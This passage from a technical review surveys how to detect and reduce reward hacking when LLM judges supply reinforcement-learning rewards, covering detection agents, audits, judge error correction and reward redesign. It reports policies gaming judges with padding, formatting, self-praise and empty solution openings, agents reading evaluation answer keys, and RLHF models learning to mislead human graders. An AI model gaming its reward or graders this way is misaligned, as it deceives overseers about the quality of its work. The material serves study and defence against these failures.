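The checks so far depend on someone knowing which feature to count. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the log and searches for the feature itself. They tested it on CHERRL, their set-up in which a known bonus lets them estimate when hacking began.

The agent received a copy of the log with the step, prompt, response, rubric and total score for each rollout. Wang and colleagues removed everything that would give the answer away, including the bonus and the score without it. The agent had four groups of tools:

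- reading responses from any step
- checking for known signs of bias, including words associated with high scores
- running its own Python code
- keeping track of its hypotheses and issuing an alert

In successful searches, the agent compared early and late responses, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often the shortcut appeared at several points in training, and then searched more closely around the point where it became more common. The alert gave a training step and the supporting evidence. If the evidence supported none of its guesses, the agent could finish without an alert.

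Wang and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that looked at three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The errors below are averages over the six runs in which hacking occurred, except for the fixed monitor's, which are averages over the runs in which it detected hacking.

| Detector | Average error in onset | Runs missed | Cost per run |
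|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 20 steps | 0 of 6 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 33 steps | 0 of 6 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, using Claude Opus | 46 steps | 0 of 6 | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor, using Qwen3.5-plus | 72 steps | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw the scores | 100 steps | 3 of 6 | $0.003 |

Most of the agent's error came from the run that rewarded a fixed format, where its estimate was 82 steps late. The format spread so gradually that the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. In the other five runs, the agent was off by about eight steps on average. The fixed monitor probably did poorly because it judged each step in isolation. A friendly closing line looks harmless unless you notice that nearly every response now has one.

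The agent was better at finding when the behaviour changed than at naming the change. In the medical run that rewarded warm or polite phrases, it attributed the change to padding and remarks about the answer itself. A version using another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, identified when self-praise began on medical questions to within one step, but labelled it a formatting template. An alert is therefore a reason to read the responses around that step and check the agent's diagnosis.

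#### No test for false alarms

All six test runs contained hacking, so the experiment can't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. This is a serious gap because an agent told to look for reward hacking may find something suspicious in any long run, since successful training also changes how a policy writes. Wang and colleagues had two other runs without hacking, but they didn't report testing the agent on them.

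The agent also worked retrospectively, with the late responses available for comparison. At step 130 of a live run, it would not have had the responses from step 400. The test also wasn't entirely independent of the agent's development, because an exploratory version had searched the log of one of the six runs. That version used a different model and mostly compared the first and last checkpoints. It put the onset at step 631 instead of 116 because it found where the exploit was obvious rather than where it began.

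A person can follow the same procedure as the agent without special tools. Once the shortcut is defined, people seem to agree on whether a response contains it. Five of the researchers labelled 120 responses as showing no shortcut, weak signs of it or a dominant one, without knowing which training step each response came from. Pairs of researchers gave the same label 85% of the time on average.

### Can the policy's own probabilities help?

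*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure that requires the log, the rubric and the saved policy, but not the judge. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the same policy is to produce those answers when it can't see the rubric.

The difference is the self-internalization gap:

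$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\,[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\,],$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, which means that each token is typically about 74% as probable without the rubric. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

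The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models provided the reference scores. In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or widened again midway through training, when the panel's score also levelled off. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

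A developer might therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. With the weak judge on medical questions, the gap was closest to zero at the same step as the panel's peak for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps before the peak for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping there would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak. Stopping where the weak judge's score peaked would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below, a modest loss compared with the 7-billion-parameter policy's total gain of about 13 points. A developer also can't recognise that peak until a few later checkpoints have scored lower.

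Two checks support the measure. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed high throughout both weak-judge runs, which suggests that the gap wasn't closing because those answers were getting worse. Response length doesn't seem to explain the effect either, because responses grew most with the weak judge (4.1 times as long in medicine, against 2.8 times with the strong judge), yet the gap stopped closing in those runs.

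The gap shows only whether the policy is still learning to follow the rubric, and any flaw in the rubric carries over to it. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the starting model's answers.

### Looking for exploits before they spread

All of these methods work only if an exploit has left some trace in the responses. The exposure measure from Lyu and colleagues works earlier, but it counts patterns in a few thousand samples and can miss rare ones. Their original policy produced one of the 14 known patterns only about once in 9,000 responses, so a sample of 4,000 would often contain none.

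EleutherAI's *Leading Indicators of Reward Hacking*, a 2026 project on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, aims to identify at-risk models before training makes them exploit the loopholes. It uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. This method draws samples from a source that produces the event often, then reduces each sample's weight according to how much rarer it is under the policy being studied.

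To build such a source, EleutherAI fine-tunes a copy of the policy on examples of exploits with the reasoning left out. The copy then writes its own reasoning, which EleutherAI uses as the opening of a response for the original policy to continue. These openings led to more exploits than openings from unrelated models or from models prompted to write them. The original policy was also more likely to write these openings itself.

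The estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude early in training, so they can't predict how often a policy will cheat. The method also requires examples of the exploit to train the copy on, so it can't be used for flaws nobody has thought of.

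## How can the judge be checked against independent evidence?

A judge's mean score can rise because the answers have improved or because the policy has learned to exploit the judge's bias, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Wang and colleagues call this a central obstacle to studying reward hacking. To distinguish the two explanations, we need evidence from outside the judge, and that evidence is only useful if its errors differ from the judge's.

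### What can people and programs establish?

In open-ended tasks, the reward often stands in for people's considered opinion, so human grading is the closest available check. But people can also be fooled on questions with a right answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. People's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, and they accepted more of the wrong answers. Graders therefore need reference material, enough time and a way to run code.

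Human graders should also grade without seeing the judge's verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors, and with 10% of the correct ratings. It also helps to mix responses from early and late checkpoints without telling the graders which is which.

A program that compares final answers is much harder to exploit than a language-model judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge model graded answers to GSM8K problems on a scale of 1 to 5, with the correct answer in its prompt. Its scores rose sharply during training, while accuracy on the test set peaked early. The policy had learned to add unnecessary brackets and HTML tags.

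But programs also misgrade answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested exact string matching on 141 answers to open-ended questions. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. A looser rule, which accepted any response containing the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

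A program that never accepts a wrong answer gives a lower bound on accuracy. Comparing that bound across checkpoints can mislead, because a policy that starts answering in full sentences may fail the program's match more often without getting worse. Someone should therefore read a sample of the responses that the judge accepts and the program rejects. For a similar reason, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o alongside their program when they compared the training reward with a more reliable one.

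Exact matching and unit tests cannot show that the reasoning is sound. A check on mathematics prompts is also weak evidence about essays written by the same policy.

### A training judge compared with a panel

When no answer key exists, developers often turn to stronger judges from other model families. The most detailed test of this approach is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. It distinguishes a judge that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that leaves out something important, two problems that look the same in a training log.

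The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the training judge marked as met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied the reward, graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

#### Errors in applying the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%.

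| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

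The exploitation rate can rise without any new exploit if the policy stops improving, because it then earns fewer genuine new credits and the judge's random mistakes make up more of the total. But other measurements suggest that the weak judge did harm. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

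The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, which a language model sorted by cause. In 36.0%, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, it credited something that the response implied but never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related claim, or just the right topic, in place of what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. At least in these runs, an auditor who sampled the judge's errors before training would have known which kinds to look for later.

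#### Gaps in the rubric

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the policy trained with the strong medical judge against its starting model on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they weren't.

Majority votes gave a clear winner both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the majority favoured the trained policy with the rubric but the starting model without it. The reverse happened on only eight.

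| Rating without the rubric, 1–7 | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, a weak judge can't explain the reversal. These rubrics mostly reward a response for including things, and a more accurate judge would do so more reliably. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and penalties carry more weight, the same conflict appeared on 237 of 718 prompts (33%, compared with 70% under these rubrics).

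The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions. The prompt without the rubric told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That rule is sensible in medicine, but it also nearly describes how the two models differed.

#### How good is the panel?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' labels with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. They assessed agreement using macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the "met" and "not met" labels. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 74.5 to 76.3, so the panel was probably the better guide.

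However, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel. The experts' labels therefore give little reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with the strong judge, and the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% may include many of the panel's own errors. The experts also labelled individual criteria rather than overall preferences, and the responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, models that no one had trained against these judges.

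Judges from different model families often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a response is good. Their disagreement is more useful, because an auditor can use it to choose which responses a person or a program should check.

### Matched edits as a routine audit

A regression on the training log may show that longer answers score higher, but not whether the length itself raised the score. Matched edits can test this. At each audit, the developer takes perhaps 100 current rollouts and removes one feature from each, such as headings, padding, self-praise or causal connectors. The judge scores both versions, and the average difference estimates how much the feature adds to the score. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.015, so a bonus of 0.04 would be distinguishable from noise.

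Because GRPO magnifies small differences in groups with similar scores, the developer should also divide the effect of each edit by the typical standard deviation within a group.

In the reformatting test in *When the Judge Gets Played*, the model that rewrites the responses may change more than the target feature. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. Suppose a response with headings scores 0.70, a plain rewrite scores 0.60, and a second rewrite that restores the headings scores 0.66. If the rewriter had changed nothing else, the last score would have returned to 0.70. Comparing the original with the plain rewrite would put the effect of the headings at 0.10, but that difference includes the rewriter's other changes. Both rewrites contain those changes, so comparing them gives an effect of 0.06. For mathematics, a program should also check that rewriting did not change the final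 answer.

#### Planting an error

The opposite test keeps the style but adds an error to the content, so the judge's score should fall. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one clinical error into an otherwise unchanged medical answer. A program checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect care. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and edited answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

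Rubric scores often didn't change in response to errors. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose had almost no effect on the score. The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact that was wrong, and they tended to miss errors their writers hadn't anticipated. In a separate test on hard pairs of correct and incorrect answers, removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but it also led judges to flag some of the original answers.

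Testing a judge with edited answers can show that it rewards headings or overlooks wrong doses, but it can't measure how often the policy is right or detect a bias that nobody thought to test for.

### Which rollouts should an auditor read?

An audit has to estimate how common errors are and find exploits that are still rare, and one sample can't do both well. The sizes of the three targeted samples below are only suggestions.

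| Number | How to choose them | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 400 rollouts | At random, one from each of 400 prompts | Accuracy, acceptance rate and judge–truth gap |
| 50 rollouts | At random from the top 1% of raw judge scores | Exploits that earn very high scores |
| 50 rollouts | At random from the longest 5% | Whether extra length is content or padding |
| 50 groups | The two best rollouts give the same answer in different styles, or a matched edit changes the winner | What the judge rewards when content doesn't decide |

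The margin of error for a proportion $p$ at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

It is largest at $p = 0.5$. With 400 rollouts it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/400) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points.

Taking one rollout per prompt matters because rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the auditor took eight rollouts from each of 50 prompts and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the 400 rollouts would provide only as much information as about 89 independent ones, and the margin of error would double to 10 points. Even with one rollout per prompt, the margin is wider for the false-positive rate, which is estimated only from wrong answers. If 80 of the 400 answers are wrong, that margin can reach 11 points.

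The targeted samples must not be added to the overall rates unweighted. Suppose 60% of the longest tenth of responses are wrong, compared with 20% of the rest. The true error rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%, but pooling equal numbers from both would give 40%. Weighting each part by its share of all rollouts corrects this, as long as the parts don't overlap. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) divide responses by the judge's confidence and weight the results this way. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

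### Can known error rates correct the judge?

Labels are expensive and verdicts are cheap, so it is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and correct its acceptance rate from then on. Let $a$ be the judge's acceptance rate, FPR its false-positive rate and TPR the share of correct answers that it accepts, or 1 − FNR. Rearranging the earlier formula for the judge–truth gap gives the policy's accuracy:

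$$p = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, it identified 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The researchers used those rates to apply the correction to its results on 65,704 pairs, and noted that this assumes the rates are constant.

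The judge's false positive rate (FPR) is likely to rise during training, because the policy is learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. An accuracy estimate that uses the FPR measured before training will then be too high. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of responses and its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.95. The estimated accuracy is (acceptance rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). With an FPR of 0.60 measured before training, this is 0.30/0.35, or 86%. If the FPR has since risen to 0.88, the accuracy is 0.02/0.07, or 29%.

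In Zhou's self-play experiment, using error rates measured before training to correct the judge's final acceptance rate would have given an estimated accuracy of 92%, when the true figure was 20%. Error rates therefore have to come from current rollouts.

#### Using one model's error rates for another

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (TPR − FPR was 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). A judge's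 ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can also differ between an early and a late checkpoint of one policy.

Even with current error rates, the estimated accuracy can still be far off, because a small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator. In the example where the FPR is 0.88, measuring it as 0.87 or 0.89 would change the estimated accuracy to 38% or 17%. Estimating the FPR to within 0.01 would take a sample of about 4,000 wrong answers.

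By then it is better to rely on the labels directly. An auditor who has labelled 400 random rollouts already knows the accuracy to within 5 points. A method called PPI++ starts from that figure and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on a much larger set:

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the accuracy in the labelled sample, the two acceptance rates come from the large set and the labelled sample, and $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse at telling right from wrong. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and half the answers are right, a large enough set of verdicts could narrow the margin of error from 5 points to about 2. With an FPR of 0.88, the verdicts barely narrow it. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

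### When should a developer pause, roll back or change the judge?

None of these studies tests a stopping rule, so a developer has to choose one, preferably before the run starts. Whether the judge still ranks answers correctly matters more than the size of the judge–truth gap. A large gap alone isn't enough reason to stop, since group normalisation cancels leniency that is the same for every rollout in a group. To check the ranking, the auditor can take groups that contain both right and wrong answers and measure how often the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half. At 50%, the judge's scores no longer favour correct answers.

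It is worth pausing training when the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising but audited accuracy doesn't, or when the ranking figure falls towards 50%. Two samples of 400 can differ in accuracy by about 7 points by chance, and auditing 20 checkpoints at 95% confidence will produce one false alarm on average, so it makes sense to label a second random sample before making any change that is hard to undo.

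If the second sample confirms the problem, it is best to roll back to the last checkpoint that passed an audit and in which the exploit was still rare. Continuing from the current weights with a better judge may not remove a behaviour that every rollout now shares.

The judge needs changing when labels or matched edits show that it misapplies its instructions. The developer can measure the new judge's error rates by running it on the responses that people have already labelled. If the judge applies the rubric correctly and the results are still worse, the rubric needs changing instead.

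#### Keeping the check independent

If the developer added the check to the reward after a successful audit, the policy would learn to pass it, including by exploiting its flaws. A high pass rate would then no longer be independent evidence of quality. A correct answer key may still make a good reward, but the developer would need another way to find out what it misses.

A check can lose some of its independence even if it is never used as a reward. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that was tuned until it matched human labels on 80% of a set drawn from 15 code directories. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them on only 51.9%. In the paper's early runs, AI agents also had access to workspaces that held earlier evaluation outputs, and the agents read the answer key. Audit answers should therefore be stored where neither the policy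 nor the judge can access them.

Choosing a checkpoint by its audit result has a milder effect of the same kind. If 20 checkpoints were equally accurate and each was audited on 400 rollouts, the highest result would still overstate accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points on average. The developer can avoid this error by testing the chosen checkpoint on a final set of labelled prompts that played no part in the choice.

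## How can the judge or the reward be changed to reduce the bias?

Once an audit has identified a bias, a developer can change the judge, change the formula that turns its score into a reward, or hide the part of the response that misleads it. Some familiar remedies have proved limited. Judges on a panel share errors, and KL penalties and reasoning judges did not prevent exploits. Having the judge commit to an answer first works only when it can solve the task. The other options also have drawbacks, and some replace one bias with another.

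### Retraining the judge

If a judge has learned to associate length or headings with quality, it needs training examples in which the two come apart.

#### Attractive wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, used its list of biases to generate such examples. They took pairs of responses with known preferences, kept the better response unchanged, and had GPT-4o write additional bad ones. Each contained a subtle error and strongly displayed one feature that can bias a judge, such as a confident tone or elaborate formatting. GPT-4o then checked that the original response was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed.

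They used GRPO to train judges that give written verdicts, rewarding correct verdicts. For scalar reward models, they used a loss function that compares the good response with all the bad ones at once. The table gives the share of originally correct choices that became wrong after biased features were added in a test.

| Judge | Ordinary training | Training with bias examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | 20.7% | 10.8% |
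| Qwen2.5-7B, scalar reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scalar reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% |

The examples mattered far more than the new loss function, which on its own lowered the scalar Qwen model's figure only to 30.4%. The three judges also became slightly less accurate, losing 1.0 to 2.6 points on unedited pairs and 2.6 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with unambiguous answers. Their results on three other benchmarks rose or fell by less than three points.

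There is a more worrying sign in the results. The new bad responses differ from the good one in both correctness and style, so a judge can learn to find the error or simply to distrust the style. Adding the biased features lowered the ordinary Llama reward model's accuracy from 79.8% to 60.0%, but it raised the retrained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 83.7%. A judge that ignored the features should have scored about the same with and without them. The stylistic tests always put the feature in the worse response, so a judge that marks down every heading would do well on them. (Some of the rise may have another cause, because the benchmark keeps only those edited pairs that a stronger model still ranked correctly.)

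A policy trained against an over-corrected judge could learn to avoid headings even where they help. To check for over-correction, a developer can add headings to the better response as well and see whether the judge starts rejecting it.

#### The same content at different lengths

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, came closer to using pairs that differ only in the biased feature. They used 3-billion-parameter scalar reward models and about 50,000 response pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses in two ways: it added or removed filler while keeping the content, or changed the content while keeping the length.

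To test whether a reward model preferred a long response A to a short response B because of length, the researchers shortened A to B's length without changing its meaning. If the model then preferred B, length had probably decided the original comparison. They made several such edits for each pair and used the majority result, which showed length bias in 47.4% of the pairs. For these pairs, they trained the model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content.

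The new label comes from a reward model rather than a person, so if the model misjudges the content when the lengths are equal, training reinforces that mistake.

Kim and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and compared the policies' responses with those of Llama-2-7B-chat. Length-controlled win rates are statistically adjusted for response length.

| Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Response length relative to the original |
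|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.5% | 19.0% | 100% |
| Retrained on edited pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 55% |
| ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the model | 11.3% | 12.2% | 50% |

ODIN's result shows that shorter responses alone don't account for the improvement, but the retrained reward model's accuracy makes the improvement hard to explain. On pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, but on the chat section of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, it fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The retrained model is therefore close to chance on both. The original model may have got many chat pairs right only because the better response was longer, in which case removing the bias revealed that it had learned little else. The win rates also come from a language-model judge, so human ratings of the two policies would be valuable.

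#### Openings of solutions as wrong answers

A failed run led to a different kind of training example. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as a reference-based judge when the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a phrase that would normally introduce a solution, which the judge marked as matching the correct answer.

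The researchers collected ten responses of this kind, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and short openings in several languages. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five sets covering mathematics and general knowledge. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
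|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with solution openings as well | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were easier to fool than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which had low false-positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o.

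The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' remedy. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task without starting to solve it. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the original set and fine-tuned the judge on the combined data. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added sentences, so the judge had generalised beyond the specific phrases it was trained to reject.

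Most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B, however, came from ordinary fine-tuning on graded answers, which had already lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Training with the fragments removed most of the remaining 1.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy. On VerifyBench, a test of reference-based judges, the judge trained with fragments scored 94.5%, and the one trained without them scored 95.0%. On the harder version of the test, the scores were 84.4% with fragments and 82.5% without.

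Results for later judges are mixed. In Lyu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, one judge accepted a lone punctuation mark on most problems, while another accepted almost none of the known patterns. Training a judge on fragments can't be expected to help it reject the plausible explanations that swayed most judges in Cai and colleagues' image study, because a plausible wrong explanation is harder to recognise than an empty fragment. A judge that rejects the known patterns may also still be unsafe to use in training, since a policy can switch to another exploit when one is blocked.

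### Changing the judge's prompt

Changing the prompt requires no training, so developers often try it first. Soumik compared several prompt-level remedies on the same judges. One prompt gave the judge five criteria to score, and another required step-by-step analysis. In a third method, the judge compared the answers twice, in opposite orders, and the result was a tie if its verdicts disagreed. The combined method used all three, which doubled the number of calls.

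On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat comparisons, the combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LLMBar, whose worse responses are designed to look appealing, it lowered Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, because swapping the order of the responses turned many correct verdicts into ties.

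Judges that agreed more with human labels were not necessarily less biased. Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown over identical plain text also rose, from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step analysis alone reduced that preference to +0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60, but both judges remained strongly biased. No method reduced the preference for padding in every model. A developer who chooses a prompt by its agreement with human labels could therefore end up with a more accurate judge that rewards formatting just as much.

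The cost depends mainly on the model. Soumik estimates about $0.001 per comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method and $0.015 for Claude. A training run with a million comparisons would cost about $1,000 with Gemini and $15,000 with Claude.

Having the judge reason step by step can also raise its false-positive rate. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before the verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts. The average false-positive rate on empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

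#### Removing what the judge doesn't need

Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better, especially in mathematics. A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers match, which it can often do without seeing the question. For Qwen2.5-72B, the change reduced the average false-positive rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A capable judge that sees the question may solve it, find that its own answer matches the reference, and credit the response for that match. On the two general sets, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% for Multi-subject RLVR, which contains factual and common-sense questions, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% for NaturalReasoning, which covers a wide range of subjects. Zhao and colleagues caution that a judge often needs the question to assess answers outside mathematics.

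Formatting differences can be removed in a similar way. Soumik recommends converting responses to a common format before judging. In a GRPO group, this would give every rollout the same headings or none, so any credit for headings would be equal across rollouts and cancel when the group's mean reward is subtracted. However, the judge could then no longer reward a useful table or penalise a cluttered page. Removing Markdown also leaves length, tone and self-praise unchanged.

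### Changing how the score becomes a reward

If the judge's bias is hard to remove, the reward formula can limit how much the policy gains from it.

#### Penalising length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for every 100 tokens. If the judge wrongly adds $w$ per 100 tokens, the part of a rollout's score that depends on length, relative to its group, becomes

$$(w-\lambda)(L_i-\bar L).$$

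Setting the penalty $\lambda$ equal to $w$ removes the bias. A smaller penalty leaves some of it, and a larger one creates a bias towards short answers.

A length penalty that is too large can punish reasoning that a problem requires. Suppose a sound solution takes 800 tokens and deserves a score of 0.90, while a flawed shortcut takes 200 tokens and deserves 0.60. A judge that adds 0.04 per 100 tokens gives them 1.22 and 0.68. Subtracting a penalty of 0.04 per 100 tokens restores the scores to 0.90 and 0.60. With a penalty of 0.10 per 100 tokens, the scores are 0.42 and 0.48, and the policy learns to take the shortcut.

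The right penalty is hard to find because $w$ may differ between prompts and change as responses grow. Comparing scores for the same response with and without padding gives a better estimate of $w$ than regressing score on length, because the regression slope includes credit for useful content. A developer can also penalize only tokens above a limit set for each prompt, or apply the penalty only to correct answers and cap it so that a correct answer always scores above a wrong one.

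A length penalty does nothing about other biases, and persuasive wrong answers can be short, as they were in C. Zhou's self-play runs.

#### Counting the judge's score only for correct answers

Where a program can check the final answer, the reward can be

$$r_i = c_i\,(1+\beta J_i),$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $J_i$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. A wrong answer earns 0 however convincing it is, and a correct one earns at least 1. The policy therefore gains nothing from a persuasive wrong answer unless the checker accepts it.

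The gated reward differs from the one Kwok and colleagues used, which added the judge's score to the correctness reward. When every rollout in a group is wrong, an added score still favours the answer the judge scores highest, while the gated reward gives them all 0. However, the policy then learns nothing from problems it never solves, which is where Kwok and colleagues wanted the judge to help.

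Gating doesn't remove the judge's bias among correct answers. Suppose all four rollouts are correct and the judge gives them 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, with the extra 0.02 for padding. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the padded answer an advantage of 1.73, whatever the value of $\beta$. Groups like this are common on easy prompts, so the policy could keep adding padding there while its accuracy looked excellent. Dropping the division, or ignoring the judge when every answer is correct, would prevent this magnification. Gating also makes the checker's errors matter more, because a correct answer that it rejects loses the judge's credit as well.

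#### Normalising each reward separately

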